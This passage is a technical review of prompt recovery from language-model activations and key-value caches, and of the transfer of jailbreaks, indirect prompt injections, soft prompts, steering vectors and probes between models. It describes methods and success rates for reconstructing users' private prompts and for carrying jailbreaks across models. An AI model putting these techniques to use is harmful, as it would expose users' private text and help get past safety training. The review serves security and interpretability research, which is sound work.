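2. For any two prompts, it is possible to construct weights that give them different activations. So h is not zero everywhere.
3. Developers start training from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution. The probability of landing on a set with no volume is zero. This remains true for all pairs of prompts together, because there are finitely many.
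4. A step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but almost never flattens part of it into a set with no volume. Training therefore doesn't create collisions.

The result covers the last token's activation alone, which is striking because that activation is a single vector, like an embedding. But the result doesn't provide a way to recover a prompt from that vector, a problem Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work. Their recovery method needs the activations of all the tokens.

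The proof also guarantees no minimum distance between activations. Two prompts whose activations differ only in the thirtieth decimal place satisfy the theorem, although a computer would store the same numbers for both. Computers also store weights at limited precision, so the possible weights are separate points rather than a continuous space. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, acknowledges that the argument about training doesn't strictly apply to such weights.

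Experiments suggest that exact collisions are at least rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.129 halfway through the network. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations and again found no collisions.

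### Rounding and noise

The error an outsider can tolerate depends on these distances. Suppose two candidate tokens would produce activations 0.6 apart. If noise has moved the true activation by less than 0.3, it is still closer to the right candidate than to the wrong one. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their method recovers the whole prompt if the error at every position is less than half the smallest distance between candidates. Von Strauss showed that no set of activations is guaranteed to withstand more than this, since a larger error could move two of them to the same point.

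He tested this by rounding the last-token activations of Llama and Qwen models. At 8 bits per number, which allows 256 values, no prompts collided. At 4 bits, which allows 16, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was crude, because the largest number in a layer set the scale for every other number in it. An outsider with the activations of all the tokens would also have more information than the last token's activations provide.

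Rounding a model's weights produces a slightly different model rather than merging activations after they are computed. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 50 of their ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights.

### Searching for a matching prompt

All the methods that use the model's weights look for an input whose activations match the observed ones. Trying every token would be slow, so most of these methods use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the activations. The outsider adjusts a trial input until its activations are close to the observed ones, then chooses the real token or tokens nearest to that input.

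Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SipIt, recovers a prompt one token at a time, checking each token before moving on. On GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, it recovered all 100 test prompts perfectly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, which can't be recovered just by guessing likely English.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski studied a variant that keeps the trial input continuous for longer before choosing a token. They also used GPT-2 small, with last-layer activations from ten-token extracts of web pages. In its standard form, the method recovered 66.9 percent of 450 prompts exactly. With more computation and more candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts exactly. If errors are equally likely at every position, the higher rate implies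 that the method would recover about 78 percent of 100-token prompts exactly. Later positions were harder, so the real figure would probably be lower.

SipIt was faster and more accurate than the variant on the same kind of text. After choosing a token, the outsider can run the model and check whether the result matches the leaked activation. With the variant, the accumulated mismatch by the end of a prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for perfect ones, so he can tell whether he has the right text without seeing the original, which someone with translated embeddings usually cannot do.

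The most common errors involved "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the input vectors of common words lie close together, so a small error can select the wrong one. They conclude that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for sentence embeddings. But Słowikowski and Majewski did not adjust their error counts for how often each token occurs, and "the" is so frequent that it would rank near the top of almost any such list. They also suggest that random strings such as passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose, but did not test this.

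### What a server could read

GPT-2 small is a poor guide to the models people use today. Fan and Wang's May 2026 study used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and four Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion. The device ran the first five layers, and the server tried to reconstruct the prompt from the activations it received. The two sets of prompts were general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical consultations averaging 112.

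The table gives results for the medical text. Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that the server recovered. Rouge-L also takes word order into account.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8% | 98.5% | 98 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99 |
| Falcon3-1B | 96.8% | 92.1% | 91 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99 |

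Results for general questions were similar. Larger models did not protect the user any better, and in the Falcon3 family they leaked more. Fan and Wang's method adjusts all the tokens at once and took about seven minutes per prompt for Qwen3-8B on one consumer graphics card. On prompts cut to a tenth of their length, it matched SipIt's accuracy of nearly 99.7 percent in about a sixth of the time.

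Fan and Wang argue that injectivity gives these results a theoretical basis, since identical activations imply identical prompts. This is true of real token sequences, but their search passes through arbitrary vectors. The theorem doesn't rule out a vector that matches the activations without corresponding to the right text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* makes the same point about inputs generated to match a model's outputs. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the high recovery rates, which are an experimental finding.

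Recovery also withstood moderate noise. On general questions with Qwen3-0.6B, this noise reduced recall from 98.5 to 86.8 percent. Noise with ten times the variance reduced recall to 3 percent but also ruined the server's answers. More carefully designed noise can work better. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) reports reducing the success of such attacks by up to 35 percent.

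### Deeper layers and longer prompts

Fan and Wang tested whether running more layers on the device protects the prompt. They used Qwen3-0.6B and set half of the numbers in the activations to zero to make recovery harder. As they increased the number of layers on the device from two to seven, recall on general questions fell from 99 to 70 percent. The extra layers helped in combination with the zeroing, but most of the prompt was still recoverable.

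Dong and colleagues recovered fewer prompts from deeper layers. On short prompts to Llama-2-7B, the share they recovered exactly fell from 53 percent at the second layer to 4 percent at the last of 32. Yet Słowikowski and Majewski's method and SipIt both recovered nearly all prompts from the last layer of GPT-2 small. The studies used different models and prompts, but they also used different search methods. Dong and colleagues searched for all the tokens together, which becomes unstable as the number of layers grows. A search that confirms each token in turn has a much simpler problem to solve at every step, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that SipIt took only slightly longer at deeper layers. The low rate at Llama-2's last layer may therefore reflect the search method rather than a loss of information.

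Long prompts were also vulnerable. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 score of 87 out of 100. For the 25 longest prompts in a mental-health collection, the average F1 was 98. None of these reconstructions was perfect, and some errors changed the meaning, such as "boyfriend" in place of "friend". Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, leaked more, and they recovered up to 64 percent of long coding prompts exactly.

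### Reading key-value caches

Caches can be even easier to read than activations. The model computes a cached value v = xW from a vector x, so if the weight matrix W has an inverse, an attacker can compute x = vW⁻¹. At the first layer, x is the token's input vector, which identifies the token. *Shadow in the Cache* reports almost perfect recovery from LLaMA-7B this way. The formula doesn't work on many newer models, because their smaller, non-square matrices have no inverse, and at deeper layers it yields a mixture of information from several tokens.

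A method that compares candidates, much like SipIt, avoids both problems. The outsider computes the cache entry for each candidate token on his own copy of the model and looks for one unusually close to the stolen entry. He needs only one layer's cache. In a stronger version of the method, he also learns in advance how close a correct match should be by observing the caches for his own texts. That version scored at least 97 on Rouge-L at the first, middle and last layers of all five models whose exact weights he had.

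The study then gave the outsider the wrong model, which makes it especially relevant to translation.

| Model that produced the cache | Outsider's model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same model | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 12 | 48 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 5 | 2 | 2 |

An outsider with only the base model of a fine-tuned target could still recover most of the text from the first layer, as measured by Rouge-L. With LLaMA-7B in place of LLaMA-2-7B, he recovered essentially nothing. *Shadow in the Cache* attributes this failure to different architectures, but the two models have the same width and number of layers. The more important difference is that Meta trained them separately, so their weights don't correspond. The experiment compared the two models' caches directly, without fitting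 a map between them, so it shows that an unrelated model is useless without translation, but not whether translation would help.

### Without the model that produced them

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that stores or transmits activations is effectively handling its users' verbatim text. This is reasonable when the recipient can run the model, as the server in split inference can, but it does not necessarily apply to an outsider who has only the activations.

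Dong and colleagues studied outsiders who lack the target model's weights but can obtain its activations for their own texts. In one experiment, they trained a text generator on pairs of texts and activations, as in generative inversion of embeddings. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached an F1 of 97 on short prompts from the same collection as its training texts. A generator trained on general requests did well on long mental-health prompts but could not meaningfully reconstruct coding prompts.

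In another experiment, the outsider recognised that the target was derived from a public model and trained the public model to imitate the target's activations. He then searched for a matching prompt as before. The best average F1 was 43, far below the results with the true weights.

Dong and colleagues came closest to reading one model's activations with a tool built for another. They trained a text generator on activations from Llama-3.1 and applied it unchanged to activations from Llama-3. Its F1 on mental-health prompts was still about 79. Meta developed the two models from closely related versions, so this result resembles the one for the BERT encoders, whose embeddings could be matched without translation.

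A search of the published literature found no test in which an outsider recovered a prompt by translating activations from an unknown language model into those of an unrelated model. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of whole texts, and their results can't be assumed to hold for activations. Encoders place texts of similar meaning together, whereas a language model's activations serve to predict the next token. Language models also often split the same text into different tokens, so their vectors may not correspond one to one. Researchers have fitted maps between two models' activations for other purposes, but they used texts that they could run through both models.

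## Why adversarial inputs transfer between models and internal perturbations usually do not

An outsider may be able to manipulate a system without a leaked vector or a map between models. He can develop an attack on his own model, then use it unchanged on someone else's. This often works if the attack is ordinary text, but usually fails if it consists of the first model's internal vectors, unless the two models are closely related.

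An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Changes too faint to see can make an image classifier label almost any photograph "ostrich". A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. In a transfer attack, the outsider develops either kind of input on a source model, which researchers call the surrogate, and then uses it against a receiving model.

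### From handwritten digits to chatbots

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and first reported that such examples transfer between models. Many images altered to mislead one network also misled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on entirely different images. Among six classifiers of handwritten digits, images altered to mislead one model caused error rates between 2 and 87 percent on the others. Random noise at least as strong caused error rates between 0 and 18 percent, so the transfer was real, but it varied greatly between pairs of models.

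Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that the surrogate can be a very different kind of model from the target. They attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using as a surrogate a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, trained with 800 queries to the service under attack. Amazon's classifier got 96 percent of the inputs altered using the surrogate wrong, and Google's got 89 percent wrong. In their tests on digits, neural networks were harder to mislead, and examples made for other kinds of classifier fooled them at most 38 percent of the time.

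One explanation for why adversarial inputs transfer is that different models have similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of inputs where a classifier's answer changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that an image of a digit was on average 1.64 units from one network's boundary in the direction of an attack, while a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. An alteration that goes slightly past the first boundary therefore usually crosses the second as well.

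Two models can also share many adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues tested two small networks of the simplest design. For an average digit, they found 44 directions at right angles to one another that misled the first network, and about 25 of them also misled the second. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, the numbers were 15 and 2. The researchers also built a set of digits on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, so transfer is common but not inevitable.

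In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues reported similar results for language models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. They then added the same strings to 388 harmful requests and tried them on commercial models.

| Model | Complied with the request alone | Complied with at least one of the added strings |
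|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

Counting an attack as successful when any of several strings works raises the reported success rate. The best single string worked on GPT-4 for 34.5 percent of requests. The same strings had almost no effect on Claude 2, which shows how much transfer also depends on the receiving model. All five models are now obsolete.

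### Images that worked on only one model

Despite these results, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between vision-language models, which take both images and text and answer in text. If they transferred reliably, an outsider could find an image that jailbreaks an open model and upload it to a commercial one. In tests on more than 40 open models, each image jailbroke the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other. Images made to work on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. Transfer was no better between models that shared a vision component or a language model.

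The attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model, and only partially. When two models started from identical components and the second received some extra training data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. On the original model the score was 87.5 percent. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score fell to about 40 percent, not far above the roughly 30 percent without any attack.

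Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim such transfer is impossible, but their results were hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Altered images had transferred between image classifiers, and adversarial text had transferred between language models, but altered images did not transfer between models that combine vision and language.

### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that a change to the input can transfer between models because models trained for the same task compute similar functions of their inputs. On their account, a change to the internal representation transfers only if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned. (This is a different team from Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, who fitted rotations between CLIP and similar models.)

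Their mathematical case takes this to its limit. One network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum of those numbers:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input. An altered input that harms one therefore harms the other by the same amount.

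Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's changes by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ exactly when Qᵀw = w, which is the condition Gupta and colleagues state. A particular δ can transfer under a weaker condition, but an arbitrary Q will rarely satisfy even that.

The quarter turn from the earlier examples shows the difference. Model A gives the first text the vector (1, 0) and the third text (0, 1), while model B gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Suppose each model computes a score, A with the weights (1, 0) and B with the weights (0, 1).

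| What the attacker does | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first text) | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces the first text with the third | 0 | 0 |
| Adds (−1, 0) to the first text's vector | 0 | 1 |

The text change lowers both scores. The added vector lowers only A's score, because in B it points along an axis that does not affect the score.

A quarter turn is an extreme case, so Gupta and colleagues also worked out what happens when Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a limited size of δ, the most harmful choice in the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. On average this is zero, and half the time the change pushes the second network's output the opposite way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

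√(2 / (πH))

In two dimensions, 64 percent of the effect would survive a turn on average. At a width of 4,096, common in language models, the average is 1.2 percent. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with the width, but by the exact formula the average falls much more slowly, halving each time the width quadruples. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially. At a width of 4,096, the bound proved in the paper puts the chance of carrying over even a tenth of the effect below 3 in a billion.

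Real networks don't compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ by more than a random rotation. The calculation also assumes that the attacker adds the same raw numbers to both representations. An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹δ to the second representation and get the full effect. In the example, adding (0, −1) instead of (−1, 0) brings model B's score to 0 as well. Q is the kind of map that translation tries to find. The result therefore shows that internal attacks fail without translation, but not whether a map learned from data would make them work.

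### Classifiers and soft prompts

To see whether real networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design on the same data. The classifiers were about 95 percent accurate and differed only in their random starting point. The researchers looked for a single alteration that would make a classifier mistake images of one class for another. When they altered the images, the attack worked about as well, or slightly worse, on classifiers it was not designed for. Attacks that altered activations inside the network mostly failed on those other classifiers, though they worked on the ones they were designed for.

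The exception was the first layer, where attacks sometimes partly transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Larger alterations made the attack stronger on its own model but didn't improve transfer, and neither did developing it on as many as seven classifiers together. These networks are as alike as separately trained networks can easily be, so a different random start is apparently enough to stop internal attacks from transferring.

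For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that enters the model before the vectors for the real words and need not correspond to any words itself. The researchers took eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, grouped by width into three sets because a vector can't be inserted into a model of a different width. The soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were made for but were overwhelmingly ineffective on the others. This evidence is weakened by the instability of the attack. Its success varied a great deal across five repetitions with different random starts, even on the source model, and when a soft prompt barely works on its source model, its failure on another is little evidence about transfer.

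The public interface of a commercial chatbot normally accepts text and images but not vectors, so an outsider could not use even a soft prompt that transferred perfectly. Images are the more interesting case because anyone can upload one, and the model turns it into internal vectors.

### How an image becomes internal

The models that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a projector converts those into vectors the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the text. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input to such a system, and that an image acts more like a change to the language model's activations. Each developer trains a new projector, so two language models could receive quite different vectors for the same image.

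Three experiments support this. In the first, the researchers attacked 16 vision-language models with text alone, developing each attack on two models and testing it on the other 14. The attacks transferred, but unevenly. The same attack could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

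The second experiment compared the models' vectors for 100 images. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, models built on the same language model again had very similar vectors. In the third experiment, the researchers bypassed the encoder and projector and attacked the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred to other models, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle. But an outsider can only upload an image, so he would still have to find one that produces those vectors after passing through a projector he may know nothing about.

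This account also fits one of the earlier failures. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between two models with identical starting components when the developers had trained only one model's projector in a separate first stage, which would give the two models different projectors.

Classifying an image as an internal change is somewhat ad hoc, because it removes an apparent exception to the rule. The 2026 evidence on whether image attacks transfer is mixed. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested images designed to make safety filters reject harmless content. They succeeded 76 to 86 percent of the time on the filter they were made for and 1 to 4 percent of the time on the others. The paper attributes this gap to the filters' different vision encoders. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, reports image jailbreaks that do transfer,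 and attributes the earlier failures to images that were overfitted to the surrogate model. If that is right, some of those failures were due to weaknesses in the attacks rather than a limit set by the models' geometry.

### Siblings and strangers

If internal attacks fail to transfer because the models' representations are misaligned, they should transfer between models whose representations are aligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models including the original. Soft prompts made for one of these models consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the model they were made for.

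They then compared the activations of related and unrelated models on 100 text samples, using CKA and the cosine similarity between two models' raw vectors for the same text.

| Pair of models | Cosine between raw vectors | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Yes, consistently |
| Developed independently | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never |

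Cosine similarity separates the two groups cleanly, but CKA doesn't. The calculation with Q predicts this, since a rotation leaves CKA unchanged but breaks an attack that uses raw numbers. A high CKA between unrelated models would even be a good sign for an outsider with a good translation method, because it would suggest that the two models differ mostly by a rotation.

There are two reasons to doubt that a high CKA score means this here. With at least 2,048 dimensions and only 100 samples, CKA would run high by chance. The formula that Gupta and colleagues give also doesn't subtract each model's average vector. If all of a model's activations share a large common part, omitting that step can push the score close to 1 for almost any pair of models. The cosine figures are more reliable, but fine-tuned siblings share nearly all their weights as well as their geometry, so the experiment can't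 show that geometric similarity alone would be enough for transfer.

### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

In the calculation with two networks, text attacks transfer regardless of how the models represent the text. But *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that similar representations do help predict whether ordinary jailbreaks transfer.

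The experiment used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 inputs, and every model answered each input ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the source model was the average score of its ten answers. It counted as a success on the receiving model if at least one of its ten answers there scored 0.5 or higher.

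For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they then measured how well strength on one model predicted success on the other, and averaged the two directions. They compared the averages with a version of nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) computed on the models' activations for 10,000 harmless prompts. Pairs with very similar representations never showed weak transfer, but some pairs with dissimilar representations showed strong transfer.

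This lopsided pattern is consistent with the work of Gupta and colleagues. Two models with similar representations will probably respond similarly, and so share weaknesses. But models can respond alike while representing their inputs differently, which would explain the dissimilar pairs. Angell and colleagues also report that making two models more similar increased transfer, which suggests the link is more than a coincidence.

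The transfer score measures whether the jailbreaks that were strong on one model tend to be the ones that work on the other, so a pair of models can score well even if few jailbreaks work on the receiving model. The researchers chose the layer for comparison because it predicted transfer best, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

They found a much tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and took this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the models are that large, and the 15 pairs they form are too few to establish a trend. Four of those pairs are within a family, including three between successive versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

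Defenders can also make use of the fact that attacks transfer between models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses the similarity of models' responses to predict which untested models are susceptible, so that a company doesn't have to run every attack on every model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) considers whether jailbreaks aimed at a large model also work on small ones reliably enough for a small model to provide early warning.

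### Shared training data as a rival explanation

Similar representations may result from something else that two models share, and the obvious candidate is their training data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two simple classifiers trained on different images of 3s and 7s. Both learn similar weights because the same differences separate 3s from 7s in each set, so similar alterations mislead both classifiers.

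Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved a version of this in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. If two linear classifiers are trained on separate samples from the same distribution, and each classifies most of its own sample correctly with high confidence, then with high probability there is at least one direction in which a large enough change makes both misclassify much of the data. Roughly speaking, both classifiers have to separate the same two clouds of points, so moving a point from one cloud towards the other eventually crosses both boundaries. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack developed on one classifier will use this shared direction, and the most natural direction for attacking one can have no effect on the other.

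In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether shared data is the main reason that language models share jailbreaks. If it is, two models trained on the same data should fail on nearly the same prompts. They started with billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on 25 collections of text, three times on each with different random seeds. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training in different orders, which gave them 150 models. Then they measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

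| What two models share | Correlation between their failures | Average failure rate on the first model's weakest tenth of prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 92% |

Using different data lowered the correlation by 0.03, while a separate run on the same data lowered it by 0.17. The separate run had the larger effect in all 25 collections. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same starting weights and data order, tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations still lowered the correlation to 0.844.

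This counts against the simplest form of the data explanation, in which models share jailbreaks because they have read the same documents, though it doesn't rule out a broader form. The 25 collections differ in their sources and filtering, but all the models had the same design and safety training, and some prompts are harder for any of them to refuse. Those common factors could account for much of the 0.779 that remains between models with different data.

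The last column matters more to an attacker than the correlations. The prompts that worked best on one model were nearly as effective on a model from another run with other data, but their ranking changed. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a second copy from the same run 67 percent of the time, but on a separate run with the same data only 27 percent of the time. So a company can't assume that testing a similar model will reveal its own model's worst weakness, but an outsider with a collection of strong attacks loses little effectiveness when using them on another model.

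The failures can also identify a model's pretraining run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues picked the correct run from 75 candidates 98 percent of the time. An outsider might try to use this to find out which base model a product was built on. But the result covers only models with the same kind of safety training, and even the largest models tested are far smaller than commercial ones.

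### Attacks carried between commercial models

For commercial models, the best evidence comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The researchers took 2,679 such attacks that had succeeded on at least one of 13 models and tried them on all 13 and two more. They used a slightly smaller set for models that could not process images. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B.

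Attacks transferred much better from robust models to vulnerable ones than in the other direction. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models.

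The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. A full account of transfer therefore has to include how robust the receiving model is, as the result for Claude 2 suggested in 2023. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which would have hidden any asymmetry in their data.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Only 44 attacks in the set came from Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so they may have designed some attacks for several models from the start. But many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally worked on, so a transfer rate of 44 to 81 percent may be close to the highest one could expect. The models date from 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. For example, 16 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini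 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The asymmetry is a disadvantage for outsiders who develop attacks only on models they can download. Open models were generally among the more vulnerable in this test, and attacks developed on vulnerable models rarely worked on the most robust ones. But outsiders may not need a surrogate model, because anyone with an account can test text directly on a commercial model, as the competition's participants did.

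## Carrying steering vectors and probes from one model to another

Internal changes designed for one model usually fail in an unrelated one, but Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would work there too if someone knew the map between the two models. Several groups have estimated such maps from data. Most of these groups study interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside models, and want to reuse their tools on new models.

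### A direction from two averages

The tools are steering vectors and probes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. To make one, they take two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same sentences in French and in English. They run both sets through the model and subtract one average activation from the other:

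v = (1/|P|) Σ h(x) − (1/|N|) Σ h(x′)

Here h(x) is the activation for input x at a chosen layer. The first sum runs over P, the inputs with the property, and the second over N, the inputs without it. While the model writes its answer, the researchers replace each activation h with h + αv/‖v‖, where α sets the strength. A model steered with a French vector may answer an English question in French without being asked to.

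A linear probe also uses a direction. It computes w · h(x) + b, and a high score suggests that the input has the property. Training sets w and b using labelled examples.

Copying a steering vector unchanged fails for the same reason that copying other internal changes does. In the quarter-turn example, the first text's vector minus the third's is (1, −1) in model A but (1, 1) in model B, at right angles to it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) found a cosine of 0.01 between two real models' directions for the same contrast, about what chance would produce. Often the vector can't be copied at all because the models' activations differ in size. Activations in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 have 2,304 numbers, and those in the 9-billion version have 3,584.

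### Three forms of map

To fit a map between two models, researchers usually run the same texts through both. Different models may split a text into different tokens, so many studies reduce each text to one vector per layer by taking the last token's activation or averaging the activations of all tokens. One vector per text is enough to transfer a steering vector or a probe, but not to recover a whole prompt.

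The simplest map is affine, meaning a matrix M and a constant vector c, chosen by least squares so that

h_receiving(x) ≈ M h_source(x) + c

A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the constant c cancels out and the translated vector is Mv. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) therefore omits c. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds it, which pushes the receiving model in the same extra direction whatever the intended behaviour.

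Probes need a map that runs the opposite way from the one for steering vectors. Researchers use a matrix N to translate the receiving model's activations h into the source model's space, then apply the original probe, with direction w, there. Since w · (Nh) = (Nᵀw) · h, this is the same as applying a probe with direction Nᵀw directly to the receiving model's activations.

A stricter kind of map can only rotate the space, and possibly reflect it. Finding the best such map is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. At a width of 4,096, an affine map has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers and a rotation has about half as many. More importantly, a rotation can't stretch or flatten anything.

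Both forms connect one layer to one layer, so researchers must choose which layers to pair. They often match layers by relative depth, so that the halfway point of one model corresponds to the halfway point of the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, a method that learns the correspondence between layers during training. It reconstructs each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers. The weights add up to 1 and can change from prompt to prompt. A small network, shared by all layers, then converts the mixture into the target model's coordinates.

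### What a flexible map can invent

If a probe for harmful requests still works after translation, the two models may represent harm in corresponding ways, or the fitting procedure may have produced the receiving model's harm direction on its own, which a flexible map makes possible. For example, a map that leaves the first axis unchanged and shrinks the second to a tenth of its length sends the direction (1, 1), halfway between the axes, to (1, 0.1), which is less than 6 degrees from the first axis. Most other directions also end up near that axis, so if it happens to be the harm direction, almost any vector will seem to translate successfully.

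Bosco and Srinivasan found this effect in practice. They fitted a map on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, using ridge regression, the penalised form of least squares that *Zero2Text* also uses. When they put random directions through the map, the results had cosines of up to 0.515 with the receiving model's harm direction. A high cosine after such a map is therefore weak evidence that the models share anything.

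A rotation preserves every angle, so it can't bring unrelated directions closer together. If a rotated probe still works on the second model, the two models' activations must already have had some matching structure. How much they must have had depends on the texts used to fit the rotation.

### Between sizes of one model

Transfer is easiest between models of different sizes from one developer, which usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported early on that a learned change of style could be transferred between language models of different sizes by direct calculation, without further training.

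Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, explain why this might work. They studied the vectors that a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Some models use the same set of vectors for reading and predicting tokens, while others keep a separate set for each. For 20,000 tokens, the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors within each model, then compared the resulting tables across models. The tables were highly correlated for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. However, the larger Llama 3 models, which keep separate sets, matched the others only in the vectors used for prediction, and the Gemma 2 models matched one another poorly.

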